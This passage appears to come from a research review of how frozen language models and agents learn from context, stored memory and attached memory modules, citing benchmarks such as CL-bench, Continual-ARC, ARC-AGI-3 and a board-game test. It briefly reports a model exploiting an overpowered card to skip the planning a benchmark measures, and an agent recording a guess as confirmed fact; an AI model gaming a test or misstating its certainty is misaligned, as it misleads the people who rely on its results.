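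In *Back to School*, Hus and Anastasopoulos (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on 16 languages with little written material. For translation out of English, a dictionary and a few similar sentences worked best for 12 of the languages, and adding a grammar book lowered the score for 13. Grammar books were more helpful for translation into English, where adding one raised the score for Natugu from 9.9 to 23.7 and for Kalamang from 27.6 to 34.8. But these books still contained their example sentences, so the gains may have come from those rather than from the grammatical explanations.

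### Languages made with a cipher

Experiments on real languages are hard to control because nobody knows exactly what a model saw in training. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, made new languages by enciphering French and Latin, replacing each letter with another letter or a pair of letters. Within one language the replacements never change, so plural endings and verb forms stay regular, and a rule about French plurals still holds in enciphered form. In half of the French tests, they also reversed the order of the letters, which turned suffixes into prefixes, and rewrote the grammar to match. Each of the 1,400 test items had its own cipher key.

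GPT-4o-mini always received the dictionary entries it needed. In some tests it also received the example sentences from the relevant passage of a grammar book, and in others the whole passage, including the explanations. Comparing the two shows how much the explanations add. A translation generally counted as correct only if it matched the reference translation exactly. With only the dictionary entries, the model got none of the translations into the new languages right, which suggests that it had not broken the cipher.

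The table gives the percentage of correct translations into the new languages when the model reasoned step by step before answering.

| What the model had to produce | With examples | With the grammar passage | With the passage, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural noun | 15 | 66 | 98 |
| Plural masculine noun and adjective | 2.5 | 31 | 95 |
| Plural feminine noun and adjective | 0 | 3 | 91 |
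| Verb form | 6 | 20 | 76 |
| Verb form and plural noun | 0 | 8 | 91 |
| Phrase such as "the crosses that we chose" | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Latin sentences of four kinds | 0–1 | 0–3 | 0–3 |

The first row is good evidence that a frozen model can follow a written rule, since the explanation raised accuracy from 15% to 66%. The Kalamang results are compatible with this, because a Kalamang translation earns most of its points for having the right words, and Gemini had to find the useful rules in a book of about 100,000 tokens. Marmonier and colleagues supplied every word and the right passage, so the model only had to apply the rules.

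Accuracy fell quickly as the number of rules grew. The French dictionary lists adjectives in the masculine singular, so for a feminine noun the model had to form the feminine before the plural. That extra step cut accuracy from 31% to 3%. Some of the decline is expected because each rule adds another chance of error. If the model gets a plural right 66% of the time and a verb form right 20% of the time, and the errors are independent, it should get both right in about 13% of sentences (0.66 × 0.20). It got both right in 8%. A purchasing agent that has to apply four new rules to one order would face the same problem.

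Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the French rules to between 76% and 98%. Most of the roughly 5,000 training items were worked solutions, and every cipher was new, so the model could not have memorised the vocabulary. But it did not improve on Latin, and its average accuracy in translating enciphered Latin into English fell from about 10% to 1%. The weight update had taught the model to apply rules like the French ones, but this did not transfer to a grammar with a different structure.

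These experiments test the middle grade of novelty at most, because a model trained on French already has the concepts of plural, gender and tense, and the new rules combine them under unfamiliar names. GPT-4o-mini was a small model, and the tests date from December 2024, so stronger models can probably combine more rules before they fail.

### Teaching a model an invented word

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways to teach a model a new word. The words stood for kinds of answer, such as a single sentence, a flattering reply or a deliberately wrong one. One method put ten examples in the context, each with an answer that fitted the word and one that didn't. The other added the word to the model's vocabulary and trained on 2,100 examples, changing only the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents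 it in the network. The rest of the weights stayed frozen, so this is a very small weight update, much like a one-token soft prompt.

The researchers measured how far each method moved the model from its usual behaviour towards the training examples:

(score with the new word − usual score) / (score of the training examples − usual score)

Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, normally averaged 42.9 sentences per answer, while the training examples averaged 1.2. A word that cut the model's answers to five sentences would close about 91% of that gap (37.9 / 41.7).

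On the five words tested both ways, the trained embedding closed about 100% of the gap for Gemma, and the ten examples closed 46%. Larger models did much better from examples alone, at 96% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 86% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Gemma's low score is partly due to its weaker ability. The comparison was also unequal, because the embedding was trained on 2,100 examples rather than ten. The larger models struggled only with deliberately wrong answers, closing about 40% of the gap, perhaps because their training had favoured correct ones.

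These words were new names for things the models could already do. Gemma could often describe in English what a trained word meant to it. The researchers had another model turn these descriptions into an instruction, which they used in place of the word. The instruction closed 83% of the gap on average, nearly as much as the word itself.

Some of Gemma's own synonyms would puzzle a person. For the word that meant a single-sentence answer, it suggested "lack", among other synonyms. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its replies from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 and also shortened the replies of Gemini 2.5 Flash. An agent that writes its own memory could similarly leave a note that affects its later behaviour in ways a human reader wouldn't guess.

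A harder word stood for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer, a concept that is difficult to describe in plain English. The model produced such answers 28% of the time with five examples in its context and 67% of the time with a trained embedding. For the easier concept of a short answer, the examples worked better, succeeding 92% of the time compared with 74% for the embedding. When the prompt asked for answers that were short, full of numbers and probable, the combined score was 0.39 with examples and 0.48 with trained embeddings.

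Embeddings thus seem most useful for concepts that people can't easily describe. But Hewitt and colleagues found that 63% of the answers to the "probable" word were also short, so the model may have learned partly from shortness, a familiar feature that often came with the new one. The hospital can describe nearly everything its agent needs to know, and its staff can check a written description, unlike an embedding.

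### A model trained on no language at all

In all these experiments, the model already knew at least one human language very well. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, removed that advantage. They trained a network of 300 million weights on 150 billion bytes of artificial sequences that contained no real text. (A byte is one of 256 values with which computers store text.)

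A small random program generated each sequence. The program had 8 to 32 values that repeatedly changed one another according to random formulas, and at each step it turned eight of them into one byte. Every training sequence came from a new program, so memorising old sequences was useless, and the network could predict the next byte only by working out the pattern from the bytes so far.

The researchers then froze the weights, gave the network Wikipedia text in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, and measured its uncertainty in bits per byte. Eight bits means guessing at random among all 256 byte values, and one bit is about the uncertainty of a coin toss. The network's uncertainty started at eight bits and fell steadily to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits, depending on the language, after a million bytes, or about 200,000 English words.

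The network also learned to compare numbers. After 8,192 examples, it picked the larger of two three-digit numbers 97% of the time when one was half the other, but only 68% of the time when they differed by a fifteenth.

The ability to learn a language's patterns from context can therefore come from practice at finding the rules behind many different sequences, rather than from knowing other languages. This makes it more plausible that ordinary language models, which train on very varied text, acquire a similar general skill along with their knowledge.

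The design did give the network some information about language. The artificial sequences share statistical properties with text, such as having a few very common symbols and relationships between distant parts of a sequence. The researchers also chose the training settings based on how well the resulting network predicted natural language. Predicting bytes is much less than understanding them, since nothing in the experiment connects the word "fish" with fish. The network also predicted text less well than modern language models do.

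Still, the network's training included no English words or spelling rules, so this experiment comes closest to the hardest grade of novelty. Fodor could have replied that English was, in a sense, among the network's hypotheses from the start, because the random programs include some noise, which gives every possible sequence at least a tiny probability. On this view, the context only had to make English more probable.

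But a network may fail to find a hypothesis that is possible in principle. After a million binary digits of π, the network still predicted them no better than chance, although a short program can compute them. Its uncertainty fell to 0.04 bits per digit, however, on the Rudin–Shapiro sequence, which also follows a fixed rule and looks random in simple statistical tests.

### Learning from supplied documents

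An agent at work more often has to learn from a manual than from a million bytes of raw text. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, Tencent and Fudan University, 2026) tests this with 500 sets of documents and 1,899 tasks. Experts invented material (such as the legal system of a fictional country), altered real material, or chose very specialised or recent sources. The model receives everything it needs in its context, so failures can't come from retrieval. Another model grades each answer, and a task counts as solved only if the answer meets all of the task's criteria, about 17 on average.

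One model tested without the documents solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so the knowledge in its weights was little help. With the documents, ten leading models solved an average of 17.2%. GPT-5.1 did best at 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 21.1%. In more than half of the failed answers, the model ignored something in the documents, and in at least 60% it misused something (many answers had both errors). In one task, Gemini 3 Pro had to plan an urgent drone delivery of hazardous goods. It correctly refused to call a function that wasn't in the manual, but it left out the airspace request that the manual required.

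These scores come from ten models that all date from 2025, and newer ones are considerably more capable. The scoring also gives no credit for partial success. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual criteria but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. It failed 281 tasks by a single criterion, and counting those as solved would have raised its score to about 37%.

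In three-quarters of those near misses, the model had broken a local rule about how to answer. For example, a manual might require a particular warning code whenever a log entry is missing, and a model that notices the gap but omits the code fails the task. Nearly all such rules could be traced to the documents, but the question pointed to fewer than a quarter of them. A search based on the question tends to find the facts it asks about but miss the rules that govern the answer, which may be why the best of the 12 retrieval, reflection and checking methods that Zhong and colleagues tried gained less than a point.

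When the researchers told the model to list the rules first, its lists covered 94% of the relevant criteria. They then had it write an answer, check it against the list and correct it, which raised GPT-5.1's score from 22.6% to 28.1% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.1% to 22.3%. The purchasing agent could do the same with the regulator's manual for Class K medicines before it fills in an order form. But even with an almost complete list, GPT-5.1 failed more than 70% of the tasks, so overlooked rules explain only part of its difficulty.

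Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* page describes a version of the benchmark with 405 tasks based on everyday messages, scattered notes and activity records, which resemble an agent's own store more than a tidy manual does. A related benchmark, *CLBench-V*, adds images, and the best of six models scored 0.28 out of 1 on it. Tencent also develops models, and its *Hy3 preview* page reports solid gains in context learning for one of them. Its earlier model came only sixth in the original test, which the team completed after that model's release, so there is no sign that the benchmark was built to favour it.

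Most CL-bench tasks are in the middle grade of novelty, because even a fictional legal system combines familiar ideas such as courts, contracts and precedents. The models did best when the documents stated rules explicitly. GPT-5.1 solved more than 40% of the tasks on laws and regulations, which is encouraging for an agent that has to follow purchasing rules.

In another group of tasks, the model had to find a pattern in data or work out how a simulated environment behaves. The average was only 11.8%. Dou and colleagues conclude that discovering a rule is harder than applying one, but the results varied with the type of data. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data, more than its overall average, but only 16.8% of those based on observational records. The hospital's order history is observational. Nobody planned the orders as an experiment, so a late delivery could be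 due to the supplier, the weekday or the weather.

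## Whether stored experience makes an agent better at new tasks

An agent's records of its own work, such as the hospital's order history, can help it repeat tasks it has already solved and get better at new ones. Suppose the purchasing agent discovers that one supplier accepts antibiotics orders only in multiples of 50. If it stores that rule, it will get the next order from that supplier right the first time. If a year of such discoveries also makes it quicker at working out the rules of a supplier it has never dealt with, it has become better at new tasks. An agent can remember solved tasks very well without getting any better at new ones, so a good test has to measure the two separately.

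### Stored cases and stored lessons

*Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), first released as AgentFly, is a forerunner of *Memento-Skills*. Its agent stores cases, each recording a task, the plan the agent tried and whether the plan worked. Before a new task, the agent retrieves similar cases, and its frozen model reads them while planning. This memory raised the agent's scores by 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points on questions outside its training distribution. Those questions still required the same kind of web research as the old ones, so an old plan could often be reused with small changes.

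*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) stores short lessons that a model draws from its past successes and failures. For the hospital, one lesson might be "Check the minimum order size before comparing prices." *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later tested this system with Gemini 2.5 Flash on four groups of website tasks. The agent did worse on all four without the lessons.

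Both results favour memory. But neither shows whether experience helps when no earlier plan fits.

### A stream of returning puzzles

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) introduces a test that separates the two kinds of improvement. It uses puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another, for example by enlarging every cell into a block. The agent sees an input grid and has to produce the output. It can ask for a demonstration, which is another input with its correct output, or submit an answer and learn only whether it is right.

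Each demonstration or wrong answer uses one point. The agent is limited to eight of each, so its budget is 16 points per puzzle. A solved puzzle counts as the number of points the agent used, and an unsolved one counts as all 16. An agent that requests three demonstrations and gives one wrong answer before the right one has used 25% of its budget.

The main part of the test is a stream of 200 puzzles based on 25 rules. Each rule comes up eight times, sometimes after a gap of more than 100 puzzles. Because the grid is new each time, a stored rule or demonstration can help the agent, but a stored answer can't. Each puzzle has a label that identifies which rule applies.

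After the stream, the researchers freeze the agent, including its memory, and give it two tests of 100 puzzles each. One test has new grids for the 25 familiar rules, and the other has 100 unfamiliar rules. The score compares the agent with a copy whose memory the researchers wipe before every puzzle:

share saved = (U₀ − U) / U₀

U is the average share of the budget that the agent uses, and U₀ is the average share used by the copy with its memory wiped. If memory cuts the average from 66.5% to 42.0%, the score is 24.5 / 66.5, or 37%. A score of zero means memory made no difference to the average.

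The simplest memory in the comparison is a software cache that stores every demonstration the agent has bought and shows it again for free when the rule returns. The cache does no learning from them. The program library prompts the model to write a Python program that carries out the rule, checks the program against the demonstrations and runs it when the rule returns. The other memories are part of prime-agent, a harness in which the model can write its own notes, functions and skills.

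| Percentage of budget saved | Qwen3.5-9B, familiar rules | Qwen3.5-9B, unfamiliar rules | GLM-5.3 Flash, familiar rules | GLM-5.3 Flash, unfamiliar rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached demonstrations | 37 | −1 | 44 | −2 |
| Program library | 65 | 3 | 81 | 5 |
| Harness memory as supplied | −1 | −1 | 12 | 0 |
| Harness memory with expert guidance | 3 | −1 | 74 | 7 |
| Notes written by GLM, guidance for both models | 34 | −5 | – | – |
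| Trained weights | 57 | 29 | – | – |

With both models, the harness as supplied saved less on familiar rules than the cache. GLM's 12% comes from a single run, and its average over three runs was 25%, still well below the cache's 44%. On unfamiliar rules, no form of memory in the table produced a saving that the researchers could distinguish from chance.

### Why the harness memory helped so little

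Part of the trouble was that Prime-agent, the framework Lorica described, often failed to load the right rule. When it loaded the rule, GLM used 10.6% of its budget. When it didn't, GLM used 23.7%, almost as much as with no memory. The comparison is fairly clean because the harness chose its records before seeing the puzzle, and it shows that a rule in plain words is worth storing if it reaches the model.

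Lenton and colleagues ran prime-agent and two other harnesses, hermes-agent and openclaw, with GPT-6 Luna, a commercial model. As supplied, none of the three measurably lowered the cost. Hermes-agent loaded its stored skills nearly every time a rule returned, but these held only general advice on method, which did not help. Openclaw never moved a memory into the file that later sessions load. Prime-agent kept nothing beyond the current session with this model, but its automatic clean-up of notes had failed to load, so the result may understate what it can do.

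Explicit instructions made a large difference on familiar rules. The researchers told the harnesses to write a program for each rule, test it on the demonstrations, store it and look for it next time. GLM then saved 74%, and the three harnesses with GPT-6 Luna at its high reasoning setting saved 62% to 72%. Asking them only to store anything useful worked for prime-agent, which saved 42%, but not reliably for the other two. The smaller Qwen benefited from the guidance only when GLM also wrote Qwen's notes.

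None of this helped with unfamiliar rules, and better retrieval would not have changed that. In one experiment, Qwen had every file GLM had stored, about 89,000 tokens, directly in its context. Its saving on familiar rules rose to 64%, about the same as after training its weights. On unfamiliar rules, its saving was 2%, which was within the noise.

Some transfer should have been possible, because 160 basic operations, such as shifting an object or filling cells, are enough to build all 400 rules in the set from which the stream is drawn. When the researchers told GLM to keep a library of such operations, it stored 75 functions, but 21 of its 25 programs just called one function that contained the whole solution. They then gave it a ready-made library of 131 functions, which GLM used in fewer than a tenth of the puzzles and which saved it no points. The possible gain was limited because GLM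 used most of its points on demonstrations, which a library cannot replace.

These results suggest that, for repeat orders, the hospital's agent should save a tested script or a specific rule under the supplier's name, with an instruction to look there first. That will probably reduce the work needed for the next order, but there is little reason to expect it to help with a supplier whose rules have nothing in common with those on file.

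### What training the weights added

The trained version of Qwen played the same stream in the same harness. For each situation Qwen met, the stronger GLM gave its own reply, including its reasoning. Training then adjusted an adapter, a small set of extra weights in Qwen's network, to bring Qwen's output closer to GLM's. This training was the only method in the table with a clear saving on unfamiliar rules, at 29%.

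Some of that gain came from learning to use the harness. Before training, Qwen solved 19% of the unfamiliar puzzles in prime-agent but 31% in a simple loop with no tools. It gave up on about two-thirds of its test puzzles in the harness, mostly because its replies contained no action that the software could read. Training raised its score in the harness to 49%. Lenton and colleagues don't say how much of the gain came from learning the harness, but about 12 of the 30 points only brought Qwen up to its score in the simple loop. The other 18 points are an improvement on that score.

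The instructions given to the teacher, GLM, also explain part of the gain. They included a page of advice on how to play, which Qwen never saw during training. When the researchers showed that page to the untrained Qwen, it saved 9% on unfamiliar rules. The trained Qwen saved 19 percentage points more.

The comparison between notes and weights is also less even than it looks in the table. The training used about 21,000 of GLM's replies, or 21 million tokens, which is 162 times what fits in Qwen's context. When the researchers instead trained Qwen only on whether it had solved each puzzle, it solved a few early on and then stopped improving. The experiment therefore shows that a weak model can absorb general skill from a stronger one through its weights, but not that an agent working alone could gain such skill. The hospital may have no stronger model whose full reasoning it can copy.

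More varied experience seemed to help. The saving on unfamiliar rules rose to 40% when the puzzles came from two streams, which covered 50 rules instead of 25. With four streams the saving was 39% at first, but 46% when the researchers retrained Qwen on all the collected replies together. Qwen did not measurably forget earlier rules, perhaps because each round of training repeated all the earlier puzzles.

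On familiar rules, however, memory was better than training. Qwen used 22% of its budget with the program library and 36% with trained weights. Qwen is a small model, and most of the tests used the easiest of the three generations of ARC puzzles. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the program library of a larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, likewise saved 92% on familiar rules and nothing on unfamiliar ones. The researchers did not train Kimi's weights, so it is unclear how much a strong model would gain from such training.

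### Which records an agent relies on

A memory can improve an agent's results even when the agent makes little use of the records' content. Zhao and colleagues checked for this by damaging the records and seeing what changed in four systems with frozen models, across 13 models and nine sets of tasks. The records were raw histories, which list every step of an earlier successful attempt, and condensed lessons, which a model had written about such attempts.

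The researchers shuffled the steps in the histories, emptied them or replaced them with histories of unrelated tasks. They also altered key parts of the lessons, or replaced whole lessons with irrelevant ones or strings of meaningless symbols. If the agent relies on a record, damaging it should worsen the agent's results.

Removing the histories, emptying them or replacing them with unrelated ones sharply reduced performance on most tasks, while damaging the lessons usually had almost no effect. The researchers found this pattern in small and large Qwen models, and again when they repeated parts of the study with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

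One possible explanation is that the histories crowded out the lessons. *ReasoningBank* stores only lessons, so it was a good way to check this. The agent did worse without lessons, as described above, but it did about as well when the real lessons were replaced with wrong ones, irrelevant ones or pure symbols. Much of the benefit must therefore have come from something other than the advice, such as having a block of text in the prompt.

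Zhao and colleagues found several causes. Many lessons were too vague to guide a decision. The model's output also depended much more on the steps it had just taken than on the lessons. On some tasks, the records made no difference because the model's existing knowledge was enough. On one set of questions that require combining facts, Qwen3-32B scored 62% with intact records and 63% to 65% with damaged ones, depending on the kind of damage.

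Lessons can also make an agent fail tasks that it completes without them. When Qwen3-32B failed website tasks in this way, 62% to 79% of the failures came from distraction, in which the agent pursued something the lesson implied instead of what the user had asked for. In other cases, the agent trusted an outdated description of a page or stopped checking too early.

This is consistent with the puzzle results, where Hermes-agent's general advice was useless but a stored rule for the exact puzzle more than halved the cost. A record's specificity seems to matter more than its length. That finding also fits the results of *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), the source of the database task described earlier. According to a later paper's summary, an agent that kept its full context did better on that benchmark than several purpose-built memory systems. The hospital's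 agent would probably learn more from the complete record of one difficult order than from a note telling it to plan ahead.

### Practice at an unfamiliar board game

A job usually falls between repeating one task and facing entirely new ones. The hospital's agent, for example, does the same kind of work every week under changing conditions. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tests something similar with *Earthborne Rangers*, a little-known card-based board game. The player explores a wilderness and can complete up to 21 objectives. The agent plays the opening of the game repeatedly and can take notes, and only its last few attempts count.

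Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over as many as 30 attempts and kept making the same tactical mistakes. Damage in this game uses up a player's cards, which shortens the day. An expert takes about 0.6 points of damage per round, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1, and random play takes 3.5. The models also tried few of the possible starting decks, although the choice of deck can double the best achievable score. A strategy guide written by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so poor note-taking can't have been the whole problem.

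Newer models have begun to improve with practice on Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. The benchmark now compares runs in which a model plays eight practice games before two that count with runs in which it plays only the two that count. The gain from practice is the difference between the model's best scores in the two sets of runs. In July, these gains were around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one setting, and other leading models had gained two or three.

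GPT-6 Astra reached a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card, according to the October update summarised on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI has since banned the card because it lets a player skip much of the planning that the test is meant to measure. Even without it, the strongest models now score above the median human on average.

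An outside audit in July found that the agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes, much like the older model that played *Pokémon Red*. Epoch AI reports that more capable models now take better notes and learn more, so the early failure was not a fixed limit of frozen weights. But improving at one game after eight rounds of practice at it is still closer to remembering a solved task than to getting better at games in general.

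### Storing the rules of a game as code

The strongest evidence for memory comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games with no instructions. The agent sees a grid of coloured cells and has to find out what its few unlabelled actions do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and a new level can change the layout, the objects and the winning condition. Scores depend on how few actions the agent needs compared with first-time human players.

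Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, had an agent store its understanding of each game as a Python program that predicts what every action will do. The agent runs the program against everything it has seen so far, corrects it if a prediction is wrong, simplifies it and uses it to plan. In May 2026 this agent scored 32.6% on the 25 public games.

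By October, Wu, Passenger and Song had reached 99.95% on the same games with Claude Opus 5 (*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Their harness logs every action and the resulting grid. The frozen model never receives the grid directly, so it has to write scripts to read the log. It keeps those scripts and its notes in a folder.

An earlier version of the agent kept its memory as prose. It guessed from a bar on the screen that its moves were limited, recorded this guess as a confirmed fact and relied on it from then on. A rule written as code is easier to check, because the agent can run it on the log to see whether it reproduces what happened. The hospital's agent could likewise write a guess about delivery times as code and run it on last year's orders.

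The agent rarely carried scripts from one level to the next. Across seven runs, scripts called other scripts 630 times, and only 33 of those calls were to scripts from an earlier level. The agent never reused or rewrote 74% of the scripts it had written before a change of level. It usually wrote new ones and carried over the general rules. In one game, it kept five functions that described how the game worked in its new simulator and replaced four that described the old level. This is modest transfer to new tasks, of the kind that GLM failed to achieve with its library of puzzle functions.

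Scores depended more on the model than on the method. With similar harnesses, Opus 4.7 scored 46.8% and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 7% to 8%. The agent reused a script, or part of one, on a later level only in the runs with Opus 5.

The public games are also easier to do well on by now, since anyone can study them and they may be in newer models' training data. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, keeps a semi-private set that it does not publish. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on that set when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 99.9%, at a lower cost, when the harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations.

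The weights were the same in both cases, so the 37-point gap came from how the harness ran the model and what it preserved. This is strong evidence that a frozen model can master an unfamiliar environment through its context. Writing code isn't essential, since the ordinary version of this test provides no tools for running it. Astra recorded objects, positions and plans in a compact notation of its own.

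But none of these scores shows that playing one game makes an agent better at the next. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, the agent could not see its files from other games. Lenton and colleagues came closer to testing this by running Kimi K3.1 Pro on new levels of ARC-AGI-3 games it had played before. It solved 65.8% of them in the prime-agent harness, with or without its memory, and 25.8% with no harness, so the harness helped but the stored experience had no measurable benefit. On games it had never seen, one version with memory saved 10%, but this was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

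Carrying old knowledge forward can also cause errors. The worst ones that Wu and colleagues found came from a number that was correct on one level and wrong on the next. The agent solved this by rewriting the script so that it would not run until someone supplied the number again. The hospital's agent could treat the supplier's rule about multiples of 50 in the same way. Its ordering script would keep the steps for placing an order but require the current minimum and pack size for each supplier, so that the agent could not unknowingly apply one supplier's rule to an order from another.

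## Memory modules trained separately and attached to a frozen model

In the puzzle experiments, Qwen clearly improved on unfamiliar rules only after researchers trained extra weights. Developers can add knowledge to a frozen model by training the new material into a separate component, called a memory module, and attaching it. Designs differ mainly in whether the module connects to the model's context, output or inner layers.

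### A second model that answers questions

Quek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *MEMO*, train a small language model on new documents and let the frozen model question it. At the hospital, the documents might be the regulator's manual on Class K medicines. A third model first turns them into question-and-answer pairs:

1. It writes questions about facts that a passage states or implies.
2. It combines related pairs into questions that need several facts.
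3. It rewrites questions that make no sense without the passage, and discards any it can't repair.
4. It adds questions that describe something and ask for its name, because models that learn a fact in one direction often can't recall it in the other.
5. It writes questions that connect facts from different documents.

The small model then trains on these pairs without seeing the documents, so it has to store the facts in its weights. The frozen model queries the small one by splitting a hard question into simple ones, narrowing the answers down to one person or thing, and asking follow-up questions about it. The two models exchange only text, so the method works even with a commercial model whose weights are private.

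Quek and colleagues compared MEMO with three retrieval systems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for MEMO and for the best retrieval system on each test.

| Test | Qwen2.5-32B, retrieval | Qwen2.5-32B, MEMO | Gemini 3 Flash, retrieval | Gemini 3 Flash, MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (sample) | 56.1 | 54.2 | 66.3 | 66.7 |
| Books and film scripts | 21.4 | 26.9 | 26.6 | 53.6 |
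| Linked facts from Wikipedia | 42.2 | 48.3 | 57.0 | 60.2 |

The gain on books and film scripts is impressive, since Gemini scored only 60.4% when it received exactly the right text. Irrelevant documents also affected MEMO less. When they made up half the collection, the two stronger retrieval systems lost about five or six points, while MEMO's score changed by less than two.

But the retrieval systems supplied at most nine passages, while the frozen model could query MEMO repeatedly. An agent that runs its own searches would be a fairer baseline. The main comparison also leaves out fine-tuning the frozen model, so it can't show whether a separate module is more accurate than further training.

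Updating the module takes a lot of compute. Quek and colleagues split the books and scripts into two batches, and training on each took about 24 GPU-hours (a measure of graphics-processor time). Training on the first batch and then retraining on both took 72 GPU-hours in total. With K equal batches, retraining from scratch on all the data so far each time a batch arrives takes K(K + 1)/2 times as much compute as training on one batch, so ten batches would take about 1,320 GPU-hours.

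A method that uses less compute trains a separate module on each batch and merges the modules' weights. This took 48 GPU-hours for the two batches, but accuracy fell from 53.6% to 34.5% with Gemini and from 26.9% to 15.8% with Qwen. The paper says the merged module still beats every retrieval system, but the reported figures support this only for Gemini.

This is a poor way to record that one licence has been withdrawn. Removing a fact is no easier, because no separate part of the weights holds it. The training pairs also carry no document labels, so the pharmacist can't reliably use the module to find out where an answer came from.

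### Blending two predictions

The nearest-neighbour store of Khandelwal and colleagues, described earlier, helps predict the next word by looking up which words followed similar passages. It needs about 40 terabytes for five billion tokens. *MLP Memory* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compressed the store into a network of one billion weights, which takes up four gigabytes.

They first built the store from Wikipedia and recorded the neighbours' vote at each position. They then trained the small network to predict both the vote and the real next token from the frozen model's internal vector. After training, the network's prediction replaces the neighbours' vote in the earlier blending formula, and λ again sets its share. The model produced its first token 2.5 times faster than with ordinary retrieval because it didn't have to search for passages or process them.

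The module can also make a correct answer wrong. Suppose the frozen model gives the right word a probability of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.2, while the module gives the wrong one a probability of 1. If λ is 0.4, the right word gets 0.42 and the wrong one 0.52. *From Lookups to Lessons* (Han, He and colleagues, 2026) found that the neighbours' votes encourage such certainty. The votes put at least 95% of the probability on one token at 87% of positions, while the frozen model's own predictions do so at 22%.

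Their module, ResMem, learns a correction to the frozen model instead. During training, the frozen model processes each text with and without relevant retrieved passages, and the module learns to supply the difference. The corrected output is

z = z_LM + γ · s

where z_LM is the frozen model's list of scores for possible next tokens, s is the module's correction and γ sets its strength. The software then converts the scores to probabilities.

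On 38,627 questions, ResMem corrected 704 wrong answers and made 381 right answers wrong, while MLP Memory corrected 633 and made 482 wrong. ResMem's average score for word overlap with the correct answers was 34.5, only slightly above the 32.8 of the frozen model alone. The model scored 29.5 with retrieval and 33.6 with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

*Mixture-of-Memories* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combines two trained modules with a router, a tiny network that sets how much the frozen model and each module contribute to each token. With Mistral-7B, the router relied almost entirely on the frozen model for punctuation and gave a module more weight for numbers. Training the whole system took about 1,800 GPU-hours.

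| Mistral-7B with | Average score on five question sets |
|---|---|
| Nothing added | 32.1 |
| Retrieved passages | 33.4 |
| Further training of all weights | 30.5 |
| LoRA | 32.3 |
| MLP Memory | 36.1 |
| Mixture-of-Memories | 37.1 |

These scores are weak evidence about learning new facts. The modules were trained on Wikipedia text from 2021, which the base models had very probably seen already. Much of the gain may therefore come from better recall of old knowledge. Retrieval also depends on how well a model reads passages, and these small models read them much worse than current models do.

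Mixture-of-Memories also had the advantage of a separate store of questions and answers from the benchmarks' training sets. In one test, this store alone added about eight points on three of the benchmarks.

Mixture-of-Memories also uses its ordinary store for new and changing facts, even though it has two trained memories. Adding a fact to MLP Memory or ResMem requires more training, whereas Mixture-of-Memories saves a question with its answer and copies that answer when a small classifier judges that it fits a new question. After Lu and colleagues stored 200 facts for each of two models, the system answered 99.5% and 100% of the stored questions correctly, and only one of 400 unrelated answers changed. But they asked each question in exactly the words they had stored, and users in practice would word their questions differently.

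### Injecting a value into the network

*Prometheus Mind* (Wind, 2026) connects a memory to the inside of a frozen four-billion-parameter Qwen model. Eleven small networks, called adapters, read, store and find facts. From "My husband Mark is a doctor", they extract the facts that the user's husband is Mark and that Mark's profession is doctor. They store each fact in a slot labelled with an entity and one of 13 relations. If the user later asks what her husband does, the adapters look up the husband and then his profession.

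The software inserts a vector into the attention mechanism at layer 35 of 36, rather than adding the answer to the prompt, so the model draws on the vector while producing its first word. Inserting it at every word made the model repeat itself ("Mark Mark Mark").

Wind first trained a network to produce these vectors. The network worked for all 68 facts in its training set but for none of eight new ones. Wind then used the model's own output weights, which contain a row of numbers for each token. The model gives a token a high score when the model's internal vector points in the direction of that token's row, so inserting the row for "doctor" pushes the model towards that word. This method needs no training and worked for seven of the eight new facts.

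Training all the adapters took less than two hours on one small computer. After that, adding a fact only requires filling a slot, and clearing that slot should remove the fact.

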